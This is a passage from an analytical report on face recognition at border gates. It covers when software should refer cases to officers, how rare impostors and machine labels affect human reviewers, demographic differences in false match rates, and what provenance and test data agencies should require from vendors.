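Even for that purpose, the warnings may not be worth much. US Homeland Security researchers tested the Open Source Face Image Quality tool (OFIQ), which implements an international standard, with 16 commercial face recognition systems. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reports that the systems were highly accurate even on faces that OFIQ rated very poor. Filtering out low-rated pictures did not reduce errors substantially, and retaking a picture sometimes brought no significant gain in quality. But Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment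 tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* quotes evidence from NIST's comparison that OFIQ is the best tool for predicting low match scores. Both findings can be right, because if the software matches nearly every picture correctly, there are few failures for even the best tool to predict. Yang and colleagues warn that a quality cut-off might also reject photos from some demographic groups more often than others.

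The hardest trigger to build is one for cases outside the system's knowledge limits, NIST's term for the limits of the conditions in which the developers tested it. A simple rule can catch some of these cases. If the developers tested only adults, the software can read the date of birth from the passport chip and refer every child. But the chip holds no information about a badly placed lamp or a new type of camera.

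Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *TransFIRA* by training a network to estimate which images it can recognise. For each training image, they measure its similarity to the average template of the same person and subtract its similarity to the average template of the closest other person. An image with similarities of 0.70 and 0.45 gets 0.25, so the network can match it to the right person, while one with 0.50 and 0.55 gets −0.05, so the network would confuse it with someone else. The network then learns to predict this difference for new faces. Tu and colleagues found that sharpness doesn't reliably predict recognition, because a network may recognise a blurred face and fail on a clear one.

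Their measure could flag pictures that look fine to an officer but are difficult for the software. However, it assesses each image on its own, so it would not flag a clear picture of an impostor, no matter whose passport they carried.

### A band of scores with no decision

To refer doubtful scores, an agency replaces the single threshold with two. The software answers "different" below the lower one and "same" above the upper one, and leaves everything in between to the officer. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out the consequences for a system that gives each case a calibrated probability p of "same":

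expected false matches = sum of (1 − p) over the cases above the band

expected false non-matches = sum of p over the cases below the band

workload = number of cases inside the band

The twenty pairs from the toy laboratory test at the start of this report show how this works:

| Band of scores sent to the officer | Automatic false matches | Automatic false non-matches | Pairs for the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
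| None (single threshold at 60) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 57 to 63 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 45 to 65 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 35 to 75 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first two referrals remove two errors, the next four remove one, and the last four remove none. Muric and Minton found similar diminishing returns in simulations of 10,000 cases. By their reasoning, review is most valuable when p = 50% and becomes less valuable as p approaches 0% or 100%.

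Their formulas assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the reviewer is as accurate as the Sydney passport officers, who accepted 14% of fraudulent photos and rejected 6% of valid ones. Let q be the chance that a traveller accepted by the software is an impostor. Without review, the chance of an error is q. With review, it is 0.06(1 − q) + 0.14q, which is smaller only if q is above about 6.5%, and hardly any traveller at a border is that likely to be an impostor.

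Review can still make sense because the two errors are not equally bad. If admitting an impostor is 100 times as bad as stopping a genuine traveller, review is worthwhile once q is above about 1 in 1,400, not counting the officer's time. How wide the band should be therefore depends heavily on how the agency weighs the two errors.

It also depends on how people respond to referrals. In an experiment before the Facewise trial, Salehi and colleagues varied how often an automated face-matching system deferred to a person. Higher referral rates came with higher sensitivity, but also more workload, lower throughput and less trust in the system. People may pay more attention when the system leaves more to them. But a wider referral band can also include easier pairs, which would raise measured sensitivity even if nobody got better at matching faces.

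The wording of the referral may matter too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports that people's accuracy in an experiment on a conservation task depended both on whether they knew the system had deferred and on whether they saw its prediction. An agency should therefore test "unsure" and "unsure, but leaning towards a match" as separate messages.

### Four impostors in a thousand alerts

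This example uses invented numbers. Out of 100,000 travellers, 10 are impostors. An alert fires for 1% of the genuine travellers and for four of the impostors.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine travellers | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |
| Impostors | 4 | 6 |

The officer gets about 1,004 alerts, and four are for impostors. One flagged traveller in 251 is an impostor, compared with one in 10,000 overall, which makes this a fairly good alert. The officer would spend about three hours comparing faces at eleven seconds each, the average time on Facewise's plain screen. With the accuracy of the Sydney group, the officer would catch three or four of the impostors and wrongly stop about 60 genuine travellers.

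The other six impostors raise no alert. If the software accepts their faces, the gate opens without an officer checking them. Suppose the agency makes the alert more sensitive, so that it goes off for 5% of genuine travellers and for two more impostors. The officer then has about 4,000 extra alerts to check, and only two of them are for impostors.

### When impostors are rare

After a few hundred false alarms, an officer may stop expecting impostors. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of the face pairs that showed different people when such pairs made up half of the test, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth.

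*You shall not pass* reports that people made more errors on whichever kind of face pair was rarer, matching or mismatched, even when that kind made up 20% of the test. It estimates that fewer than 1% of real passengers show a fake ID and argues that laboratory results therefore probably understate how many fake IDs officers miss.

Other experiments have not found this effect. Kokje and colleagues gave 78 people three blocks of 40 face pairs, along with an AI's verdict on each pair. Different-person pairs made up 50%, 10% or 5% of a block, and the percentage made no significant difference to accuracy. Two earlier studies without AI had similar results. A meta-analysis in the thesis *An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables* found no significant effect of how common different-person pairs were. A follow-up experiment found that people who knew how common these pairs were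 were less affected by it.

The experiment by Kokje and colleagues is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks. Their rarest condition contained only two different-person pairs, so the result depended heavily on how difficult those two were. People also leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare, and this change in response bias would make an officer miss impostors. Kokje and colleagues point out that Papesh and Goldinger told people whether each answer was right, while the studies that found no effect did not. This difference might explain the disagreement, and officers rarely get such feedback.

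An agency should plan for some extra misses. Even 5% is more than ten times the share of impostors among the 1,004 alerts above. Telling officers how many alerts turn out to be real takes little effort and might help, given the thesis's finding about people who knew the rate.

### The false matches people find hardest to see

Some impostors are hard to catch however often they turn up. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, using false matches from four commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they found the score thresholds that gave false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These thresholds mark out three ranges of scores. A pair in the highest range scores above all but 1 in 100,000 different-person pairs.

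The researchers compared 2,290 good-quality, passport-style images of 2,087 people, leaving out pairs of twins. From each range, they took the three highest-scoring different-person pairs for each algorithm. They replaced one pair to avoid showing the same person twice. They also added three same-person pairs that scored just above the strictest threshold. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged the 12 pairs for one algorithm. The volunteers had no time limit and saw no verdict, score or other machine output. They answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

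The table shows the share of false matches that reviewers accepted as the same person, with the overall result in the bottom row. The middle figure in that row and the rows for single algorithms come from the sensitivity and bias that Edakoth and colleagues report.

| Algorithm | Lowest range (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | Middle range (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | Highest range (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) |
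|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% |

In the paper's data, detection fell from 91.5% to 79% at the strictest setting, and the share of errors that people missed more than doubled. In one sentence, the paper wrongly describes this as a drop in detection of more than half.

Sensitivity (d′) fell slightly from 1.81 in the lowest range to 1.70 in the middle one, then more sharply to 1.24 in the highest, where the people in the photos looked most alike. There, reviewers were also less inclined to answer "different", and they accepted significantly more false matches from algorithms B and C than from A and D, although all four had comparable error rates.

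The study's design limits how well these percentages apply to a border. Nine of the 12 pairs were false matches, which may have made people unusually suspicious. They accepted only 67% of the same-person pairs, so reviewers this wary would stop a third of genuine travellers with similar pairs of photos. The differences between algorithms are based on three pairs per range, so one pair of very similar faces could shift an average a lot. Trained officers might do better, but worse pictures or seeing "match" on the screen might make them do worse. Still, misses increased for all four algorithms, so the increase is probably not due to a few unusual pairs.

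Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter thresholds make human review harder. Each remaining error is harder to catch, but this doesn't mean an agency should loosen its threshold, because a stricter one leaves far fewer missed impostors. Among a million pairs of strangers, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and at the rates above reviewers would accept about 88 of them. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 produces 10, of which reviewers would accept about two. However, the stricter threshold also rejects more genuine travellers.

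### Confident errors raise no alert

False matches with the highest scores are the hardest for people to spot. They are also the furthest above the threshold, so an alert based on low certainty doesn't flag them.

Suppose an agency sets its threshold at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and has the system alert the officer to every match that scores below the 1-in-10,000 level. Among a million pairs of strangers, the system would make 1,000 false matches and alert the officer to 900 of them. Reviewers spot more than 90% of pairs like these. The other 100 would pass without an alert, including those in the range where reviewers accept one in five.

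This is a good result for strangers paired at random, because most of their false matches are close to the threshold. But impostors can choose a passport whose photo resembles them, and a closer likeness tends to get a higher score. In Geradts's tests on synthetic faces, 7% to 9% of lookalike pairs appeared to be strong evidence of a match.

A wider band would help, and with good photos it need not affect many genuine travellers. All four algorithms in the study by Edakoth and colleagues rejected at most 1% of same-person pairs, even at the threshold of 1 in a million. An agency using one of them could therefore refer every match below that threshold and still refer at most 1% of genuine travellers. Photos taken at a real gate are worse, so the share would be higher there.

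Extending the band above that level is impractical because nearly all genuine travellers score there, and the system would soon send large numbers of them to the officer. Moving the band therefore can't catch two sisters whose photos score as high as two photos of the same woman. Edakoth and colleagues had too few images to test false matches in this range, but they expect people to do even worse on them.

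A warning about image quality also wouldn't help if the picture was sharp and well lit. A warning about untested conditions might help, but only if the developers knew they hadn't tested the system on siblings and the system could detect that a sibling was at the gate.

### Random checks, second reviewers and second algorithms

An agency could send some travellers to an officer at random, whatever their scores. In the example with six unflagged impostors, checking 1% of the travellers without alerts adds about 990 checks. At the Sydney officers' accuracy, for every two million travellers, this would catch about one impostor and wrongly stop more than 1,000 genuine travellers. Random checks are therefore a poor way to catch impostors, but they could help the agency estimate how many get through. For that, officers would need to establish identity by questioning travellers and examining documents,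 because comparing the faces again could repeat the software's mistake.

A second reviewer would help more with cases that someone is already looking at. In Adelaide University's *Checking it twice* (2026), people judged the same 80 pairs three times. Their accuracy stayed at around 80% each time, but they often changed their answers. Combining two answers from the same person improved accuracy by about 6%, and combining three by about 8%. Combining answers from two people improved it by about 8.5%, and from three people by up to 12%.

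A second reviewer helps most with errors that vary from person to person. If two reviewers each miss 21% of the highest-scoring false matches and their errors are independent, both miss only about 4%. If the same pairs fool everybody, both still miss 21%. The real figure is probably in between. If either reviewer's objection is enough to stop a traveller, adding a second reviewer also stops more genuine travellers. At Sydney's rate of 6% each, two independent reviewers would stop almost 12% of the genuine travellers they checked. A second reviewer also cannot catch impostors who never reach the first.

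A second algorithm can catch mistakes that the first makes with high confidence, because it can compare every traveller's face without adding to the queue at the desk. The system would alert the officer whenever the two algorithms disagreed, however confident the first was. It would give no warning when both made the same mistake, and the study by Edakoth and colleagues suggests that this happens quite often. The four algorithms' top-range selections contained nine different pairs of people, and three of those pairs appeared in the selections of two algorithms. That is a lot of overlap, given that the researchers chose the pairs from almost nine million comparisons.

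People make some of these mistakes too. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people and algorithms tend to err on the same pairs, and the University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are* reports general agreement between AI and 4,000 participants about which faces look alike. The remaining six top-range pairs each appeared in only one algorithm's selection, so a second algorithm might have caught some of them. An agency could test this before buying by running both algorithms on siblings and other lookalikes and counting the false matches they share.

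The agency could show those false matches to its own officers as well. Edakoth and colleagues recommend choosing between products partly by how well people catch each algorithm's errors. If two algorithms are equally accurate, the better choice for a staffed border is the one whose mistakes officers catch more often.

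## Telling officers about training data and test results

An algorithm's training photos partly determine whether it mistakes one stranger for another. Facewise listed its training collections for officers, with the race and gender of the people in them, to meet the sourcing criterion in MAST. An officer can do almost nothing with such a list. Results from tests on photos like those taken at the gate are more useful, although the agency can act on most of them more easily than the officer can.

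### How training photos shape errors

If the training photos include few older West African women, the network may not learn to tell such women apart well and may give them similar templates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives the extreme example of a network whose training photos include only one Black person, which would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person.

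NIST describes the result as a shift in scores, with different-person pairs from the under-represented group scoring higher than those from other groups while the threshold stays the same. Even a modest shift matters, because false matches come from the high end of the score distribution. Suppose different-person scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above its centre. About one pair in 32,000 is then a false match. If another group's curve is one standard deviation higher, the threshold is only three standard deviations above its centre, and the rate is about one in 740, or 43 times as high.

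Same-person scores may rise too. Both genuine travellers and impostors from that group then pass the gate more easily than those from other groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) illustrates this with an algorithm that makes more false matches in one group but misses fewer genuine ones. The agency can't easily fix this with separate thresholds, because a system usually can't change its threshold according to who is in the picture.

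The ages, cameras and labels in the training data also matter. A network trained without photos of the same person taken ten years apart can't learn how ageing changes a face, and training on studio portraits doesn't prepare it for photos from a badly lit kiosk. If someone has labelled photos of two sisters with the same name, training makes the sisters' templates more similar.

There is good evidence that training data can make a system more accurate for some groups than for others. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian ones. But it also reports experiments in which networks trained on balanced data still did worse on some groups, and others in which less balanced data gave better and more equal results. Hairstyles, beards and lighting also affect the errors. So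 nobody, including an officer with ten seconds, can work out a system's error rates from the make-up of its training data.

### Three public face collections

Huber's and Estrada-Real's teams tested explanations on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photos from Yahoo! News with names taken from the captions. Men appear in 77.5% of the images. A good result on LFW therefore mainly reflects performance on news photos of men, rather than on photos taken at passport gates.

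MS-Celeb-1M is far larger, with ten million images of about 100,000 public figures. Microsoft compiled it from the web without asking the people in it, who included journalists and activists as well as film stars. Microsoft took it offline in 2019, but copies stayed in circulation. The developers of ArcFace, the network that Ozturk and colleagues compared with their own, had trained versions of it on a cleaned-up copy. Deleting a collection doesn't remove what existing networks have learned from it, so a vendor's software may still depend on withdrawn photos.

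BUPT-Balancedface includes equal numbers of images of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces to try to fix the imbalance. Later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently took up more of the picture. A table of race and gender, like the one in Facewise, would show perfect balance but would not show this difference. The four categories are also crude, since "Asian" includes both Chinese and Japanese faces.

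### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record describes where images came from, whom they show, and how they were collected and labelled. The usual format for a collection is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. In it, the collection's makers explain why they built it, what it contains, how they gathered and labelled the data, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed later that year, report the finished model's test results separately for different groups and conditions.

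For a face-matching system, the record should cover at least these points:

| Entry | A problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Source | Most of the people are celebrities |
| Consent | Nobody asked the people pictured, and the publisher has since withdrawn the photos |
| Demographic make-up | Three-quarters of the images show men |
| Collection dates | All the photos of each person are from the same year |
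| Cameras and conditions | Faces from one region fill more of the frame |
| Labels | Two sisters appear under one name |
| Known gaps | There are no children |
| Synthetic share | Many of the faces are computer-generated and may score differently from real ones |

Agencies also need this record for the test data. A mislabelled test photo can make an algorithm look worse than it is. If one woman appears under two names and the software correctly matches her photos, the evaluator counts a false match. When the true false match rate is one in 15,000, one such error per 15,000 pairs doubles the measured rate. The Federation of American Scientists notes that these errors may be more common in photos from some countries than from others, which would distort comparisons between groups.

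### Why test results say more than a training list

Test data should contain people who weren't in the network's training data. If a network was trained on celebrities, its training data may include the celebrities in a public test collection, so Grother and his colleagues at NIST keep their test photos private, and vendors can't train on them.

Test conditions should also resemble those in which the agency will use the software. Facewise's algorithm scored 95% in development but was right on only about 60% of the hard pairs that officers saw. Group differences also change with the pictures, so a warning based on one set can name the wrong group for another. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* describes a Homeland Security test of matching selfies to identity documents. Black participants had the highest median false non-match rate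 on controlled images, at 0.35%, while people aged 31 to 45 had the highest on uncontrolled selfies, at 0.19%.

Testing the matching algorithm on stored photos also leaves out the camera. Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching* reports on a trial in which volunteers passed through 40 combinations of camera system and matching software. In 36 of them, most errors happened while the system was acquiring the picture. Acquisition also introduced larger differences between demographic groups than matching did. An agency that paired the best algorithm in NIST's ranking with a poor camera could lose much of the benefit, and it could not learn this from a list of training photos.

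### False matches by region, sex and age

NIST has by far the most data on false matches. It makes over a billion comparisons, each between high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Region of birth stands in for ethnicity, which NIST's records don't contain, and NIST picks countries with little recent migration from other continents. For each algorithm, it sets the threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000.

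The Federation of American Scientists analysed the March 2025 results and found that, among the ten best algorithms, the average false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35.

These differences can compound. With the best algorithm, the rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65, a 358-fold gap. That ratio is imprecise, because such narrow groups contain less data and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds noise. But multiplying the three averages above gives about 307, so the gap is roughly what one would expect if the effects of region, sex and age multiply.

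Even the rate of one in 15,000 is worse than the overall rate, presumably because the overall figure includes many pairs who differ in age or origin and are easy to tell apart. The agency should ask for the rate among people of the same sex, age group and region, because an impostor usually shares these with the passport's owner.

False non-match rates vary much less between groups. NIST measures them by comparing airport entry photos with good portraits, at an overall false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The Federation describes the differences as relatively small.

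Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his company finds a gap of only about 1.5-fold between racial groups. That could reflect a better algorithm, different images or a different way of measuring. Klare has an interest in reporting a small gap, but a buyer could check his figure by testing the product on its own travellers' photos.

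### Genuine travellers whom the system rejects

The US Department of Homeland Security tests complete systems, including cameras, with live volunteers. According to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition*, the department published results for eight of its 14 uses of the technology on 17 January 2025. The figures below, from MeriTalk, are success rates, so they cover genuine travellers and do not measure how often an impostor would pass.

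| What the department tested | Lowest group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching at the border, by skin tone | 98% (darker) | Over 99% (lighter) |
| Global Entry touchless portals, by age | 97% (18 to 30) | Over 99% (other ages) |
| ID check at airport security, by self-identified race | 98% (Black) | Over 99% (white) |
| Prototype PreCheck lane, finding a face in the picture | 88% | 97% |

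The last row shows the most serious problem. That software had to detect a face before matching could begin, and it was worse at detecting faces with darker skin. Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems* says the security agency added a manual photo step, which takes two or three seconds. Staff could fix the problem at the camera without knowing anything about the training data.

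The small differences in the border tests are hard to interpret. The department designed that round to detect differences of five percentage points or more, so it doesn't know whether gaps of one to three points are real. In a group of 200 volunteers, for example, two more failures would lower the success rate by one point. NIST's collections are large enough to detect very small differences, but its stored photos come from other cameras and other checkpoints. *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024), by the US congressional watchdog GAO, found that researchers had studied performance in real-world settings much less than in laboratories.

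Another Homeland Security study, covered in Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain*, found that 57% of algorithms gave lower scores to same-person pairs when the person's skin tone was darker, and that glasses affected 96% of the algorithms. The finding about glasses is much easier for an officer to use, because the officer can ask any traveller to take them off.

### Are the critics using old figures?

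Many accounts of bias in face recognition still rely on research from 2018 and 2019. *Gender Shades*, the best-known 2018 study, tested software that guesses a person's gender, which is a different task from matching faces. The main 2019 source, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, covered 189 algorithms and photos of people from 24 countries.

Biometric Update's *Cherry-picking old stats undermines US border biometrics criticism* criticizes how campaigners use the NIST study. One group wrote that "these algorithms" misidentify Black faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. The original statement was about "many of" the algorithms, so it doesn't apply to a border agency that uses one of the others. The article also cites NIST's 2022 update, in which many algorithms had improved significantly and some showed little or no difference in error rates between darker and lighter skin.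 It acknowledges that most still made more errors on darker-skinned people.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* makes a different objection, that an error rate can be 100 times higher for one group and still be tiny. That is sometimes true, and if an algorithm errs once in a billion comparisons for one group and twice in a billion for another, the doubling doesn't matter. But an error rate of one in 50 isn't tiny. A chart of accuracy would show it as 98%, next to 99.99% for the group with the fewest errors, and both would look excellent.

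Newer figures still show the problem, though the complaint about old ones is fair. The 23-fold gap is from 2025 and applies to the ten best algorithms. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Civil Rights Implications of FRT* (2024) concluded that false matches remain more likely for Black people, people of East Asian descent, women and older adults, even with the highest-performing algorithms.

In one gallery-search example from NIST's December 2025 slides, false alarms are about 200 times more common for East Asian women than for European women. In another, they are about 19 times more common for West African women than for European women. Another algorithm keeps every group within three times the rate for European women. The makeup of the gallery affects these ratios. It held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to match an East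 Asian woman falsely. If false matches occur only within a group, correcting for this reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold. The same correction widens the West African gap to about 50-fold, because the gallery held fewer West African women than Eastern European women.

Changes over time have also differed between vendors. Among eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions to NIST, the Federation found that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their gaps by region, sex and age, while SenseTime's had grown. An agency can therefore learn very little about the product at its own gate from a general statement about "face recognition", old or new.

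### What can an officer do with a group error rate?

Suppose the screen shows that false matches are more common among older West African women, and a 70-year-old woman from Ghana has just passed the gate. The officer might look at her more carefully, but the arithmetic does not support doing so, even though it seems sensible.

Suppose one traveller in 10,000 in every group is an impostor, and each impostor carries a random passport from someone of the same sex, age group and region. In a group with a false match rate of one in 50, about one accepted traveller in 500,000 is an impostor. In a group with a rate of one in 15,000, about one in 150 million is. The first share is 300 times the second, but almost every accepted traveller in both groups is genuine. Impostors who choose lookalikes will pass more often, but even if all of them passed, only one accepted traveller in 10,000 would be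 an impostor.

Re-examining accepted travellers from the worst-served group would therefore mostly mean stopping genuine ones, about 6% of them at the Sydney officers' accuracy. A high false match rate in a one-to-one check does little harm to honest members of the group until officers respond by stopping more of them. (Searches by the police are different, because there a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.)

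The officer's extra look may also help less than usual. People tend to be better at recognising faces of their own race, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, so an officer of another race may struggle with the same faces as the software.

A rejection is weaker evidence that a traveller is an impostor if the system wrongly rejects that traveller's group more often. Suppose a gate catches every impostor and accepts 98% of genuine darker-skinned travellers and 99% of genuine lighter-skinned ones. If each group has 10,000 travellers, including one impostor, the gate rejects the impostor in each group, along with about 200 genuine darker-skinned travellers and 100 genuine lighter-skinned ones. About one in 200 rejected darker-skinned travellers is therefore an impostor, compared with one in 100 rejected lighter-skinned travellers. An officer who knows this has a reason to be less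 suspicious of a rejected darker-skinned traveller.

This is the best argument for telling officers about group differences, and it supports doing so in training. At the desk, the message "the face is underexposed, take another picture" leads to the same action, applies to anyone in bad light, and doesn't require the software or the officer to decide anyone's race.

The agency has better ways to deal with false matches. In the bell-curve example above, raising the threshold by one standard deviation for everybody would bring the worse-served group back to one false match in 32,000. It would also send more genuine travellers to the desk, spread over all groups. The agency could also buy software with smaller gaps between groups.

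### Who should receive which facts

| Fact | Where it belongs | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in this picture, such as glasses or bad light | Screen | The officer can correct it at once | Most such warnings concern genuine travellers |
| This case is outside the tested conditions | Screen | The officer knows to rely on the document and on questions | The system must be able to recognise such cases |
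| Error rates at this kind of checkpoint, with examples of false matches | Training | Officers rarely learn from their own mistakes | The figures go out of date with each new camera or software version |
| Why errors differ between groups | Training | It discourages officers from treating a rejection as proof of fraud | Some officers may stop more people from the groups they hear about |
| False match and false non-match rates by group, at the agency's threshold | Purchasers and auditors | They can change the threshold, the lighting or the vendor | Laboratory figures may not hold at the gate |
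| Provenance of training and test images | Purchasers and auditors | It reveals missing consent, gaps and overlap between the two sets | It predicts errors poorly, and vendors may refuse to supply it |

Officers could reasonably object that they should be able to see everything because they are responsible for the decision. An agency can let them read the full record away from the desk instead of putting it on the screen. A single accuracy figure on the screen is short, but it is the same for every traveller, and it can change how readily people accept the machine's answer, as experiments described later in this report show.

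The argument against telling officers about group differences, even in training, should be tested, because nobody appears to have measured whether such training makes officers fairer or leads them to stop more people from the groups concerned. An agency could do this by comparing how often trained and untrained officers stop genuine travellers from each group.

### When vendors keep their data secret

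Commercial developers generally don't say what they trained their systems on. They regard the mix of photos as a trade secret, and publishing the photos would compromise the privacy of the people in them. The Federation of American Scientists expects that most developers use large numbers of photos from the internet or from their own users.

Testers can measure a system's errors even if the vendor keeps its workings secret. Grother describes NIST's evaluations as black-box tests that protect the vendor's intellectual property. The vendor supplies the software, NIST supplies the photos, and neither has to show the other anything more. Klare told the Federation that these evaluations had also helped his company find and reduce performance differences between racial groups.

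But a buyer can't learn from a black-box test whether the people in the training photos consented or whether the photos came from a withdrawn collection. The buyer also can't learn why one group gets more false matches, and so can't judge whether more training data would help. The Federation suggests that governments encourage vendors to describe their data, and the steps they took to balance it, without releasing the images. A border agency is a large customer, so it could make this a condition of purchase and have the vendor give the details to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The law also requires some documentation, which a later section covers.

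Vendors take part in NIST's tests voluntarily, as the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights notes, and the algorithm a vendor submits is a prototype that may differ from the one it sells. The contract should therefore name the exact version NIST tested and require the vendor to repeat the group tests before it installs a new version.

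## How the machine's answer and score change a reviewer's judgement

Even the simplest screen shows the officer the system's answer, "same" or "different". In experiments, people lean towards that answer whether it is right or wrong. They also overrule it fairly often when it is right, so people working with a good algorithm usually do worse than the algorithm alone. Adding a similarity score does little to improve their accuracy, though it can change how sure they feel.

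### What a label does to a judgement

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with a green "same", red "different" or yellow "unresolved" label already on the screen. Thirty undergraduates at the University of Kent took part in each of three experiments. Each student judged 210 pairs, only 15 of which showed two different people. The researchers chose the labels themselves rather than using real software. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved".

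The researchers told one group to ignore the labels and another to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. A third group also had to check each pair, but saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs and got feedback on the first 70. The table shows how much accuracy fell when a label was wrong instead of right.

| Group | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore the labels | 9 points | 8 points |
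| Told to check them | 18 points | 22 points |
| Told to check them, after a long run without wrong labels | 25 points | 39 points |

The 39-point drop is based on only 30 answers, because each student in that group saw just one different-person pair with a wrong label. But the group did significantly worse on wrongly labelled pairs overall than the students who were trying to ignore the labels. Officers also see a long run of correct answers before a wrong one.

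The students also did not always follow the labels. Those checking them rejected 15% of the correct "same" labels and 30% of the correct "different" ones.

A label might do harm by distracting people from the faces, or by changing how alike two faces must look before they answer "same". Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested which it was in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They analysed the answers of 343 paid volunteers in Maryland, who rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper with no time limit. Some volunteers saw no labels, while the others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair and were told that the labels came from a computer or from another person. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels were right only half the time.

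| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The volunteers could still tell faces apart about as well as before, as the differences in d′ are within the margin of error. The difference in bias between the two labels is outside that margin, and volunteers needed less likeness to answer "same" after reading "same person". The label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers distrusted other people (18%) than computers (8%).

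Howard and colleagues describe the label's effect as a full step on their seven-point scale, but that applies near the middle, where "not sure" can become "somewhat certain this is the same person". The average rating moved by only 0.39 of a step. A label therefore matters most for faces the officer is already unsure about.

### Overruling a better judge

In both of those experiments, the labels were wrong far more often than a modern algorithm would be. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) used more realistic labels. The researchers ran five experiments online and analysed data from 608 volunteers in the UK. Everyone judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84, half of them same-person pairs. During the second set, some people saw a line such as "Computer says: same", while control groups saw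 "offline".

The answers came from a real algorithm that had classified all 168 pairs correctly. To create mistakes, the researchers reversed some of its answers. In most of the experiments, they reversed the answers for the pairs closest to its threshold.

| What people saw | Algorithm alone | People alone | People with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Answer and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
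| Answer from a less accurate algorithm | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with no accuracy figure | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Answer from a very poor algorithm | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| The same, with no accuracy figure | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Answer, with mistakes on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Answer, with mistakes on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

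Good algorithms made people more accurate, and the control groups did not improve. But no group was as accurate as a good algorithm. In the first row, people got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the algorithm got two wrong. They must therefore have overruled at least 12 of its correct answers, even though the researchers had told them how accurate it was.

Leaning towards the label is not a mistake in itself. If an algorithm is right on 97.6% of both kinds of pair, its "same" is about 41 times likelier for a same-person pair than for a different-person pair, which is a likelihood ratio (LR) of 41. In the bell-curve model of a reviewer, the best response is to move the threshold for answering "same" by

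shift = ln(LR) / d′

standard deviations, down after a "same" and up after a "different". For these volunteers, whose d′ was about 1.67, that comes to 2.2 standard deviations, which is a very large shift. They would then accept almost every answer and correct only about one in twelve of the algorithm's mistakes. Their accuracy would be 97.7%, compared with 97.6% for the algorithm alone.

This calculation assumes that people and the algorithm make independent mistakes and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If so, an average volunteer can add almost nothing to a very good verdict, however sensibly they use it, but a reviewer with a d′ of 2.6, the figure for the Sydney passport officers facing live applicants, could correct about 45% of the mistakes and reach 98.4% accuracy.

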